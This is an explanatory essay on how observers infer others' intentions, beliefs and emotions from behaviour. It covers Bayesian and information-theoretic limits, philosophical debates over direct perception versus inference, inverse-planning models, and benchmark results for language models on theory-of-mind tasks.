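# What observation can and cannot reveal about another agent's thoughts

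## What it means to read a mind from outside

Mindreading means working out another agent's mental states from evidence, such as where she looks, how she moves, what she says or what a scanner records from her brain. Mental states include intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions, a focus of attention, a sentence said silently to oneself, a mental image and experiences such as pain. Otterski (2026), in *Mindreading*, calls the word neutral between rival theories of how people do it. Philosophers now tend to prefer it to the older term "theory of mind".

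A woman at a dinner table reaches for a water bottle, and a man across the table watches her. She is the target, the agent whose mind someone is trying to read, and he is the observer. He might want to know whether she is attending to the bottle or to the small child next to it, and whether she will fill her own glass, fill a neighbour's, or move the bottle out of the child's reach. If she fills the neighbour's glass, he might wonder whether she is being kind or trying to end a conversation. He might also want to know whether she believes the bottle holds water when someone has refilled it with gin, whether she is bored, and what words, if any, are running through her head as her hand closes on the bottle.

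*Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) uses a version of this scene to show that the same reach can have a different meaning depending on who else is present. The scene also shows that the reach can reveal a lot about what the woman will do in the next second but almost nothing about the words in her head.

### The chain from thought to observer

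Her thought reaches the man only through several steps. A mental state affects her behaviour, such as how high she lifts her wrist or whether she glances at a glass. The behaviour shapes a signal, which here is the light reaching his eyes but could also be the frames a camera stores. The observer then forms a judgement from that signal.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes a chain of this kind, dividing any communication system into a source, a transmitter, a channel exposed to noise, a receiver and a destination. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) applies a similar chain to feelings, tracing a speaker's emotion into measurable features of the voice, then into a listener's impressions of those features, and finally into the listener's guess at the emotion. A telephone is built to pass on messages, but a woman moves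 her arm to fetch the bottle, and anything her movement reveals about her thoughts is mostly a by-product.

Information is lost at every link. Between thought and behaviour the loss can be total, since a sentence someone thinks silently may leave no trace in how their arm moves, and two different intentions may produce the same reach. People also mislead on purpose. Keck and colleagues point to penalty takers, who alter their movements so that the goalkeeper will expect the wrong shot.

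The losses between behaviour and signal are physical. The bottle hides her fingers, the light is poor, and the man sits at a bad angle. A camera would miss whatever happens between two frames.

Finally, the inference depends on the observer, who may look away, miss a detail or misread what he has noticed. In *Accurate Personality Judgment*, Funder (2012) lists the conditions for judging another person's character accurately: relevant behaviour must be available to the judge, who must detect it and use it correctly. The same conditions apply to interpreting a reach for a bottle, and the judgment fails if any one of them is not met.

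Information about a mental state can be lost in encoding or in readout. Encoding is how much information about the state a signal contains, which is what an ideal observer could extract from it. Readout is how much of that information an actual observer uses. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, found a gap between encoding and readout when people watched others reach for a bottle to drink or to pour. The angle of the hand helped distinguish the two intentions, but few viewers used it.

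Estimates of encoding depend on what researchers choose to measure. Bänziger and colleagues found that listeners relied heavily on how rough or unsteady a voice seemed, but the available acoustic measurements explained those impressions poorly, so listeners were picking up something the measurements missed. A low estimate may therefore mean that the signal is poor, or only that the researchers measured too few features.

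### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose the man has watched the woman reach for the bottle many times this evening. She filled her own glass in 70% of those reaches and a neighbour's in 30%. Before he sees her arm move, the probability that she will serve a neighbour is therefore 30%. This is the prior, the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

He has also noticed that she tends to hold her wrist high when she pours for someone else. She does so in 60% of those reaches, against 20% of the reaches for her own glass. These two figures are likelihoods. A likelihood is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a hypothesis were true. Out of 100 invented reaches, the numbers come out like this:

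| What she does | High wrist | Low wrist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills her own glass | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Fills a neighbour's glass | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Now she reaches with a high wrist. Of the 32 reaches that look like this, 18 end at a neighbour's glass, so the probability that she is about to serve a neighbour is 18/32, or about 56%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Bayes' rule is the general form of the sum:

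posterior = (likelihood × prior) / overall probability of the evidence

Here that is (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.32.

The prior matters as much as her movement. If the neighbours' glasses are nearly full and she serves them in only 10 reaches out of 100, the same high wrist gives a posterior of 25% that she is serving them, so the sensible guess is now the opposite one. If she held her wrist high equally often under both intentions, the likelihoods would cancel and the posterior would equal the prior, however closely the man watched. Philosophers and scientists speak of underdetermination when several mental states fit the same behaviour equally well.

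The table also shows why any mindreader should be judged against chance level, the accuracy that guessing without the signal would achieve. With two equally common outcomes, chance level is 50%. In this example it is 70%, because someone who said "her own glass" every time without looking would be right in 70 cases out of 100. Someone who watches her wrist is right in 74 (the 56 low reaches for her own glass and the 18 high ones for a neighbour's), so the wrist adds only four percentage points.

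Keck and colleagues had 38 pairs of people play rock-paper-scissors, where blind guessing succeeds 33.3% of the time. A program trained on the players' wrist movements identified the coming move in 47.6% of cases. Opponents chose the best reply to the move indicated by the wrist movements in 39.2% of cases. This is only an indirect measure of how well they read the movements, since a player may pick the matching move for some other reason.

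### How much can get through

To compare links in the chain one needs a unit. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A switch with two positions stores one bit, in Shannon's example, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so that singling out one of eight equally likely intentions takes three bits. When the possibilities are unequal there is less to find out. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a mental state T is

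H(T) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. For the 70/30 split at the dinner table it comes to 0.88 bits.

The information that a signal S holds about T is the amount by which the signal reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Chodrow (2017) explains this with playing cards in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*. The suit of a random card carries two bits of information. Learning that the card is red leaves one bit unknown, so the colour gives one bit about the suit, while the card's number gives none. By the same measure, the height of the woman's wrist gives about 0.11 bits about whose glass she will fill.

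Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. A bit about whether she will pour counts the same as a bit about whether she is grieving, so a figure in bits measures how much uncertainty was removed but not whether it was worth removing.

With this unit one can state a firm limit, the data processing inequality: no later stage of the chain can hold more information about the thought than an earlier stage does. Write T for the thought, B for the behaviour, S for the signal and J for the observer's judgement. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, then

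I(T; B) ≥ I(T; S) ≥ I(T; J)

Chodrow's proof is short. It counts the information that behaviour and signal together hold about the thought in two ways:

I(T; B) + I(T; S | B) = I(T; S) + I(T; B | S)

The second term on the left is what the signal adds about the thought for someone who already knows the behaviour. It is zero, because the signal came from the behaviour and from nothing else that bears on the thought. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(T; B) is at least as large as I(T; S). The same argument applies to the next link.

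Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory, gives the example of a yes-or-no answer that passes through two links, each of which sometimes flips it. If yes and no are equally likely and each link flips the answer one time in ten, the answer is right 90% of the time after the first link and carries 0.53 bits of information about the original. After the second link, it is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot recover the lost information by thinking harder.

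Lost information also puts a floor under the error rate. Fano's inequality, which Xie derives in the same lecture, implies that the probability of a wrong guess is at least

(H(T | S) − 1) / log₂ N

where N is the number of possible thoughts. Suppose the woman has one of sixteen equally likely words in her head, which makes four bits, and the signal holds one bit about it. Three bits of uncertainty remain, and the formula gives (3 − 1)/4. Every possible observer, however clever, will be wrong at least half the time. Limits of this sort bind anyone who works from partial signals, unlike the perfect reader whom philosophers and game theorists imagine, who knows or predicts another mind without error.

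The inequality applies only when everything the man at the table learns about the woman's intention comes through her movement. But he has also seen the child, he remembers the last ten reaches, and he may know that the woman is thirsty. He may therefore know more about her intention than the movement alone could tell him. In Keck and colleagues' games, models built on the history of earlier rounds accounted for more of the difference between winning and losing than the movements did.

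Analysis can be useful even though it cannot add information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages hold plenty of information in Shannon's sense about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal them, but a person reading the scrambled text learns nothing. Decryption adds no Shannon information, but it makes a great deal of the existing information usable. A decoder, a program trained to turn recordings of brain activity into a label, a sentence or a picture, can do the same for the information in a recording, but it cannot restore what the recording failed to capture.

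A brain recording measures activity before a person moves their arm, so it isn't limited to what the movement reveals. But the scanner also loses some information.

### Having a mind, having a thought, doing something

Whether the target has a mind at all is an old question in philosophy, known as the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes this "thick" doubt, that everyone else might be an unfeeling automaton, from the "thin" everyday doubt about what another person is thinking or feeling. The calculations above do not settle the thick doubt, because every hypothesis in them already assumes that the woman has an intention.

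Researchers often confuse what someone is thinking with what she will do. Otterski points out that an observer who sees a hand move towards a cup can predict, without considering the person's mind, that she will pick it up, because hands that move towards cups tend to end up holding them. The same doubt applies to a famous 1978 experiment, in which a chimpanzee called Sarah picked out photographs that showed what a human actor was trying to achieve. She may have understood the actor's goal, or she may have recognised a familiar pattern of behaviour. The doubt also applies to the rock-paper-scissors study, where the program learned to predict the move a player made. It is safe to assume that players in such a game intend the moves they make, but actions match intentions much less reliably at a dinner table, where the woman may reach for the bottle meaning to drink and put it down again when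 the telephone rings.

The primate psychologist Whiten argued in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996) that mindreading is less clearly distinct from the skilled prediction of behaviour than it looks. "Mind-reading is not telepathy", he wrote. An observer has only the target's behaviour and its surroundings to go on, so mindreading must itself be a special way of analysing behaviour. He therefore asked when reading behaviour starts to count as reading a mind. Even telepathy might not help an observer. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thought it "no better than the telephone", because an experience that I came to share with you would be mine and no longer yours.

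People who accept all this still disagree about how much an observer can learn about another's thoughts, and they hold four broad views. The first is that thoughts are visible in behaviour. *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) takes this view of the intentions behind a movement. The second is that thoughts are hidden causes, which an observer infers from their effects much as a physicist infers electrons. The third, more sceptical view is that behaviour cannot settle what an agent is thinking, because different states of mind can always fit the same conduct. The fourth is that thoughts are out of reach only until someone builds better instruments.

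## The view that thoughts can be seen in behaviour

Much research on how people understand each other assumes that nobody can observe another person's mental states. The psychologist Alan Leslie wrote in 1987 that the mental states of others are "completely hidden from the senses", so that people can only infer them. In *The Unobservability Thesis*, Overgaard (2017) examines this assumption and the arguments that rest on it. Defenders of direct perception think this assumption is false. In their view, an observer can sometimes see that someone is angry or intends to drink, much as they can see that someone is tall.

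According to Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people see mental states such as pain in each other's behaviour. John McDowell follows him, holding that we see another person as a whole human being, rather than seeing bare movements and then inferring a mind behind them.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to talk about a person's mind is to talk about how she acts and tends to act. He rejected the picture of the mind as a ghost inside the machine of the body. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is just the way those things fit together.

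Shaun Gallagher brought a related idea into the modern debate about mindreading. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, compares seeing what someone feels or intends with seeing his own car. He sees his car directly, without first seeing a red mass and a shape and working out that they add up to his car. Like others who hold this view, he draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as it seems to the person who has it. The phenomenologist Max Scheler had written: "It is in the blush that we perceive shame, in the laughter joy."

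Gallagher thinks perception of this kind is enough to understand other people in most everyday encounters. In *Seeing Subjectivity*, Krueger and Overgaard broadly agree with him but think he overstates the point, since perception is often not enough with strangers or when someone has a hidden motive. In *Seeing mind in action*, Krueger (2011) argues that minds are visible because some thinking and feeling extends beyond the brain into gestures and facial expressions, so anyone who sees the gesture sees part of the thinking.

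Ansuini and colleagues, who approached the question experimentally, wrote that intentions become visible "in the surface flow of agents' motions", because why a person acts affects how she moves. Their opening example is Wittgenstein picking up a poker during an argument with Karl Popper in Cambridge in October 1946. He may have meant to threaten Popper, or he may only have been waving it for emphasis. The example is awkward for their case, because a crowded room watched him and the witnesses later disagreed about what had happened.

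These writers don't all mean the same thing by seeing a mental state. It could mean that the behaviour is the mental state, that it is the visible part of the state, or that it is such a reliable sign of the state that the observer needs no conscious inference.

### Behaviour as the whole of the mental state

Logical behaviourists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel held that statements about minds can be translated into statements about behaviour. On Hempel's strict version, "Paul is in pain" means something like "Paul is crying". On Gilbert Ryle's milder version, it means that Paul tends to cry, shout or hold on to something for support.

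If this view were right, mindreading would pose no special problem. Someone who knew everything a person did and would do in every situation would know everything about her mind. Nobody could have a thought that made no difference to what she did or would do, and two people with the same behaviour and tendencies could not have different feelings.

Krueger and Overgaard give the counterexample of a man who is angry at work but keeps a straight face. Ryle could answer that the man would shout if his colleagues left the room. But that depends on whether he believes they have gone and whether he wants to keep his temper, and those are the sort of mental states that behaviourists hoped to define in terms of behaviour. Hilary Putnam's imaginary super-Spartans are a harder case, because they feel pain without even a tendency to show it.

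Adding tendencies makes behaviourism more plausible, but it also weakens the claim that minds are visible, because an observer can't see a tendency that isn't being exercised. Sugar's solubility, for example, can't be seen while the sugar sits in the bowl, even though anyone can watch it dissolve. The philosopher Colin McGinn, quoted by Krueger, writes that "our eyes do not respond to woulds and might have beens".

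Behaviourism is easily confused with other views, such as the claim that observers can often predict an action without considering the person's mind, as when they see a hand moving towards a cup. Borg points out that this claim is about how observers make predictions and leaves open what mental states are. She also thinks people can predict and explain actions from behaviour only if they already have beliefs about each other's mental states.

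### Behaviour as a visible part

The philosopher Pierre Jacob argued that defenders of direct perception face a dilemma. Either a scowl constitutes anger, in which case they are behaviourists, or it does not, in which case an observer sees only the scowl. Krueger and Overgaard reply that "constitutes" can mean "is the whole of" or "is a part of". They argue that an observer sees anger by seeing the part of it that is in the face, just as someone can see an iceberg when only its tip is above the water. On their view, the feeling and the brain activity are other parts of the anger, which the observer doesn't see.

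If an expression is part of the emotion, blocking the expression should weaken the emotion. Krueger and Overgaard cite people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis and often describe muted feelings. One said, "These feelings are there but they are probably reduced." Another reported stronger emotions after she learned to copy the gestures she saw in Spain. In other studies, people reported weaker emotions after Botox injections, which limit facial movement. People induced to frown or grimace reported the matching feeling. All this work dates from before 2012, and later attempts to repeat some of the best-known facial feedback experiments have given mixed results.

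The evidence that thinking can be seen in behaviour comes from gesture. Researchers asked children and adults to remember a list of words or letters while explaining how they had solved a mathematics problem. The participants remembered more of the list when they were free to gesture, perhaps because gesturing did some of the work of explaining. Children's gestures can also show a correct method that they cannot yet put into words, and an attentive teacher can see it.

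These findings show that expression affects thought and feeling, but not that it is part of them. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who criticise this line of argument, point out that a spinning bowling ball knocks down pins without the spinning extending into the pins. Krueger answers that gestures and expressions differ from pins because they feed back into the process that produced them, and he compares them to the pistons of an engine. Adams and Aizawa have a counterexample in the air conditioner, whose thermostat and cooling coils belong to the same closely linked system, although only the coils cool the air.

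The experiments cannot settle whether facial expressions are part of emotions or only influence them, because in either case the emotion would weaken when the facial muscles stop working. The man with Moebius syndrome also said that he still had feelings. This doesn't refute the view, because an emotion could still exist without its visible part, just as an iceberg can lose its tip. But it does mean that the visible part may be small and dispensable.

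Even if a scowl is part of anger, an observer could see the scowl without recognising it as anger. Krueger and Overgaard accept that someone who mistakes a look of disgust for sadness or the start of a sneeze has seen the disgust without realising it. Overgaard gives the example of a cuttlefish, which a person can see without seeing that it is a cuttlefish. Mindreading requires seeing that someone is angry or disgusted, and an observer may fail to do this even when the visible expression is part of the emotion. Similar expressions can also belong to very different states of mind, as when one person smiles from joy and another from good manners.

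### Behaviour as a reliable sign

The most modest version of direct perception leaves the mental state inside the head and claims only that an observer can recognise it without inference. In an example Overgaard takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a trained physicist looks at a hooked trail in a bubble chamber and reports a mu-meson, a subatomic particle, without stopping to reason about it. The trail is not part of the particle, and a beginner looking at it sees only a trail.

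If people read faces in this way, recognition should be quick and should persist despite what the observer knows. It should also go wrong whenever someone shows the sign without being in the state. Krueger and Overgaard suggest a test with a photograph of a woman's angry face. The face looks angry at once when the photograph is upright, but when it is upside down, the viewer has to think more about the curve of the mouth and the angle of the eyebrows. The woman still looks angry after the viewer learns that she is an actress following instructions, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

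This is good evidence that recognising an expression works like perception. The actress is not angry, so it is much weaker evidence that people see anger itself rather than an angry look. Krueger and Overgaard concede that the result fits a rival account equally well. According to the philosopher Joel Smith, an observer experiences another person's misery along with her frown, much as he experiences the back of a tomato while seeing only its front. The phenomenologist Edmund Husserl had already noticed a weakness in this comparison. An observer can walk round a tomato to see its back, but he cannot bring someone's misery itself into view by changing position.

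Becchio, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing mental states*, turn the question into one of measurement. They propose that the observability of a mental state, *o*, depends on how much information about it the behaviour contains, *I*, and how efficiently observers use that information, *b*, with an error term *E*:

o = f(Ib + E)

The two quantities correspond closely to encoding and readout. If either is zero, human observers cannot see the mental state in the behaviour and must rely on some other kind of reasoning. On this approach, the question of whether minds are observable has no general answer. Researchers must answer it separately for each mental state and each kind of behaviour, first by measuring the information the behaviour carries and then by testing whether observers pick it up.

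They also redefine "direct", proposing that perception of a mental state is direct to the extent that features of the behaviour predict which mental state the observer will perceive. Researchers can test this definition, but it is too broad on its own because it doesn't require the observer to be right. If a footballer's run-up fools every goalkeeper in the same way, it predicts very well what goalkeepers will perceive, even though they are wrong about where the ball will go. The definition therefore needs the first half of the programme, which checks that the movement contains information about the real intention.

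### Jekyll, Hyde and the scalpel

*The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) questions whether people can read minds by simulating the movements they see. In its example, Dr Jekyll picks up a scalpel to cure a patient, and Mr Hyde picks up the same scalpel with the same hand to cause pain. Both men intend to grasp the scalpel and make a cut, but their further purposes differ. If their movements are identical, Dr Watson can see that each man means to cut, but he cannot tell why from the movements.

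Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Intentions in the Brain* that the movements would differ. People grasp a bottle differently when about to pour from it than when about to lift it, and the researchers propose that Watson could recognise Hyde from his reach alone, even in an operating theatre.

But someone who pours from a bottle has a reason to grasp it differently, because she has to move her wrist differently next. The same incision calls for the same grip whatever its purpose. The group's evidence about social purposes is closer to Hyde's case, since people reach faster when they compete than when they cooperate. People who are competing, though, have a reason to hurry. Hyde has no comparable reason to handle a scalpel differently from a surgeon, and if he hopes to pass for one, he has a reason to handle it the same way.

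A better reply is that Watson can see more than a hand. Jekyll's patient is under anaesthetic, a nurse is standing by, and in half an hour Jekyll will stitch up the wound. In *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, Spaulding reports an argument by Dan Zahavi, a defender of direct perception, that relying on such context does not turn perception into inference. Even seeing a coffee cup on a desk depends on background knowledge and surroundings, and people don't ordinarily say they infer the cup.

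This defence works in many cases, since a surgeon's purpose usually becomes plain over an hour in a familiar setting. But the evidence now comes from the setting rather than the stroke, and Watson has to know what operating theatres are for to use it. He may also have to wait to see whether the man stitches the wound, which doesn't help if he must decide now whether to stop him. And no amount of context would expose a surgeon who operates impeccably but privately enjoys the thought of the patient's pain.

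Defenders of direct perception often cite an experiment that raises the same problem. Researchers showed people films of a tea table, of a hand grasping a cup, and of the same grasp at the tea table. They measured activity in brain areas associated with mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Activity was strongest for the grasp at the table, and the researchers concluded that these cells represent the intention to drink. As Spaulding describes it, however, the hand moved the same way with and without the table, so the movement cannot explain the extra activity. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, argues that the observer first identifies the intention and that mirror neurons then compute which movement would carry it out.

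Spaulding thinks that the claim that people see intentions relies on an ambiguity in the word "intention", and that without the ambiguity the claim is either banal or highly implausible. The scalpel example suggests how this might be so. Watson can obviously see that a man is about to cut, but it is hard to believe that he could see the man's reason for cutting in a single stroke.

### What is left to argue about

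Ordinary vision involves a lot of unconscious work, since the brain has to detect edges and surfaces and build a three-dimensional object from the light that reaches the eye. If that work counts as inference, people infer that a coffee cup is in front of them as much as they infer that someone is angry. Defenders of direct perception accept that the work happens but do not call it inference. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Adam Waytz, who hold that people do infer mental states from behaviour, accept that people seldom notice doing so. They think the inference is so routine that people are no longer aware of it.

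Overgaard identifies a narrower underlying disagreement. Everyone agrees that mindreading takes some cognitive processing, and hardly anyone thinks it always takes conscious reasoning. The open question is whether perception alone can classify a person as angry, as it perhaps classifies an animal as a dog, or whether some further system is needed. How fast people make the classification, and whether they can avoid doing so, are both relevant evidence.

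Suppose someone looks at Jack's flushed face and clenched fists and recognises that he is angry, and on another occasion looks at the same face and does not recognise his anger. The two experiences presumably differ. Jack's anger may have become part of what she sees, or she may see the same face both times and add the thought that he is angry only on the first occasion. Overgaard offers this comparison as a way to investigate what the experience of recognising anger is like, but leaves the answer open.

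Jack's face is equally informative whether an observer sees his anger directly or infers it. If people also flush and clench their fists when they are embarrassed or in pain, an observer who sees anger at a glance will be wrong just as often as one who infers it from the same evidence.

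## The view that thoughts are inferred as hidden causes of behaviour

Someone who infers Jack's anger works backwards from his flushed face to its hidden cause, as a doctor does from a rash to an infection. The doctor doesn't need to see the infection, but she has to know which illnesses cause which rashes. An observer likewise needs some idea of how mental states produce behaviour.

Some mental states are harder to infer than others. Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, sorts them by whether they are mostly effects or mostly causes. Perceptions and emotions are mostly effects of a person's situation, so an observer can often predict them without watching the person, as when guessing how someone feels after missing a train. Beliefs, desires and intentions are mostly causes of behaviour and vary greatly between people. To infer them, an observer has to watch what a person does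 and draw on knowledge of that person's past.

Inferring thoughts from behaviour looks circular, because an observer often can't tell what someone is doing until she knows what he wants. Malle's answer is that some behaviour, such as reaching, walking or screaming in pain, needs hardly any interpretation. Observers can start there and use what they learn to interpret the rest.

### A theory of minds, or one's own mind as a model

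According to theory-theory, people understand each other by applying a tacit theory of minds. The theory would include generalisations such as "people who want a biscuit and think the biscuits are in the tin will open the tin". Few people could write the theory down, just as few could write down the grammar of their own language. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) summarises the version held by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, who compared ordinary people to scientists forming hypotheses.

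According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed, an observer uses her own mind as a model of the other person's. She imagines being in his position, works out what she would want or do there, and attributes the result to him. She doesn't need a theory of how people choose between coffee and water, because she can make the choice herself.

The two accounts predict different mistakes. An observer who simulates other people should tend to attribute her own knowledge and tastes to them. Malle gives the example of a speaker who mentions "Lara" without explaining that she is his wife, because the name is so familiar to him that he doesn't notice his listener has never heard it. An observer who relies on a theory should go wrong where the theory's generalisations fail. Malle notes that speakers often rely on what everyone in a community knows, and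 that this fails when a listener turns out to belong to a different community.

In principle, one could tell these mistakes apart by comparing observers. If a tea drinker and a coffee drinker both simulate the same man, each should err towards their own taste, whereas if they both apply the same false theory, they should make the same mistake.

Using oneself as a model often works well. In an experiment that Malle discusses, a researcher asked two strangers to give their opinions on a topic and left the room. One said "You go ahead", and the other began smiling before the sentence ended. Malle suggests that she recognised the mock generosity because she didn't want to go first either. He concludes that people have several tools for understanding each other, including their own reactions, general knowledge and familiar routines. For example, a diner who hands the menu to a waiter with an outstretched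 hand may not be thinking about the waiter's mind.

### Inverse planning

Inverse planning is a way to infer the hidden causes of an action by calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people understand actions. Planning means working out what to do from a goal and some beliefs. The observer reverses this process, working out from the action which goals and beliefs would have made it sensible.

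She first needs a model of how the other agent chooses. Let U(a, m) be the utility of action a for an agent in mental state m, meaning what he expects to gain from it minus what it costs him. The usual assumption is that he picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(a | m) = exp(β × U(a, m)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, m))

The sum runs over all the actions open to him, and β measures how reliably he picks the best one. When β is 0 he chooses at random, and when it is very large he almost always picks the best action. In between, he makes small mistakes fairly often and large ones rarely.

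The observer then uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule and multiplies it by her prior for each combination of goals and beliefs:

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m)

Suppose a man in an office walks past a water tap to reach a coffee machine. Walking to the tap would have cost him 1 and walking to the machine costs 3. A drink he wants is worth 5 to him, and a drink he doesn't want is worth nothing. With β at 1, an observer who considers three explanations gets these results:

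| What the man has in mind | Prior | Utility of tap | Utility of machine | Probability of going to the machine | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any drink | 0.45 | 4 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.09 |
| Wants coffee | 0.45 | −1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.74 |
| Wants any drink but thinks the tap is broken | 0.10 | −1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.16 |

If he wants any drink, the tap is the better choice, and he goes to the machine with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(4)), which is 0.119. If he wants coffee, walking to the tap would be wasted effort, and the same formula gives 0.953. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.054, 0.429 and 0.095. Dividing each by their sum, 0.578, gives the posteriors in the last column.

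His walk is strong evidence that he doesn't simply want the nearest drink. But it can't distinguish a man who wants coffee from a man who thinks the tap is broken, because both would walk to the machine with the same probability. Wanting coffee was 4.5 times as probable as the mistaken belief before he moved, and it still is. It ranks higher in the table only because its prior was higher. The problem is general, since researchers have proved that behaviour alone cannot uniquely determine an agent's goals.

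A second tap on the way would help to distinguish wanting coffee from the mistaken belief. Suppose this tap has a walking cost of 2, and the man has no reason to think it is broken. A man who wants coffee would pass both taps with probability 0.94. A man who wants any drink and distrusts only the first tap would pass both with probability 0.27, since he would usually stop at the second. If the man passes both, wanting coffee becomes about 16 times as probable as the mistaken belief. How much an action reveals therefore depends on what else the agent could have done.

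### Wanting a lunch that isn't there

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. They made short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, shared two parking spots, so at most two could be there on any day. In one animation the student can see the Korean truck when he leaves his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

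People who watched this said that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. There is no Mexican truck in the animation, so to work this out they had to consider a desire and a false belief together, rather than just what he moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 volunteers rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Their ratings across 73 scenarios correlated with the model's predictions at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

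The researchers also tried simpler models:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only movement towards or away from each truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that leaves out false beliefs or effort can't predict what people think the student believes, and is worse at predicting what they think he wants. The movement model is closest to the idea that observers read mental states directly from behaviour. It predicted people's judgements about beliefs as well as inverse planning did, but the researchers had fitted it separately to each kind of judgement. Its predictions also mostly fell into two clusters, while people's ratings were more finely graded.

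In the second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for lunch and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew which carts he preferred and that his two favourites might be closed. In one case he looked at the north spot, went on to the west spot, and came back to eat at the north one. People concluded that his favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north. Across all the paths, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.91 for inverse planning and 0.61 for the movement model. This is better evidence for inverse planning, because people had to reason about the walker's mind to locate carts they couldn't see.

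The students were animated figures with no real thoughts, so the correlations measure how well the model agrees with people's judgements, not whether those judgements were right. Much of the model's fit for desires came from differences between seven broad types of scenario, and its finer predictions about desires within each type added almost nothing. The researchers had also dropped five of the original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the experiment can't show how people interpret irrational behaviour.

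The experiments also do not decide between theory-theory and simulation theory. Baker and colleagues describe the observer as using an intuitive theory of how people think and act. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes the same calculation as an observer running her own way of choosing actions in reverse, which sounds much more like simulation. The formula specifies what the observer works out, and she could do so by applying a theory or by simulating.

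### Inverse planning with language models

The food-truck model needed a complete list of trucks, parking spots, desires and beliefs, which the researchers wrote by hand. In most situations nobody has such a list. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoToM* that a single mental state may have infinitely many possible values. Their system uses a language model to propose a few plausible hypotheses and to estimate the probabilities that link them to behaviour. It then adds further mental states or earlier events to its model of the agent until its answer is certain enough, though that answer may still be wrong.

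*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that has to work out what its human partner is building. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did.

Gelpí and colleagues tested how much explicit use of Bayes' rule helps in inferring preferences from behaviour. In one of their scenarios, someone walks far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to a Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best, Chinese next and Mexican least. The language model GPT-4o had proposed this and 19 other hypotheses, so an even spread of probability would give it 5%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when judging the hypotheses directly. The figure rose to 48.4% when GPT-4o only estimated how likely each step was under each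 hypothesis and a program applied Bayes' rule.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, reused the food-truck scenario. Their language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the instructions and pictures and wrote a small program describing the campus and the student. A standard inverse-planning program then did the inference. The results correlated with people's judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.52 and 0.45 by reasoning about the scenes itself. When Gemini both wrote the program and did the inference, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so most of the advantage came from the explicit inference. However, o3 did about as well as the combined system in most of a set of mazes with keys and gems.

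Other tests have correct answers. One benchmark shows videos of a person searching a flat and asks what she believes or wants. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 81.3% for inverse planning combined with a large language model, against 93.0% for people. On the goal questions alone, Gelpí and colleagues' system scored 67.5%, against 74.0% for people. GPT-4 by itself scored 34.0%, worse than guessing, largely because it missed nearly every question in which the person had just changed her mind about where something was.

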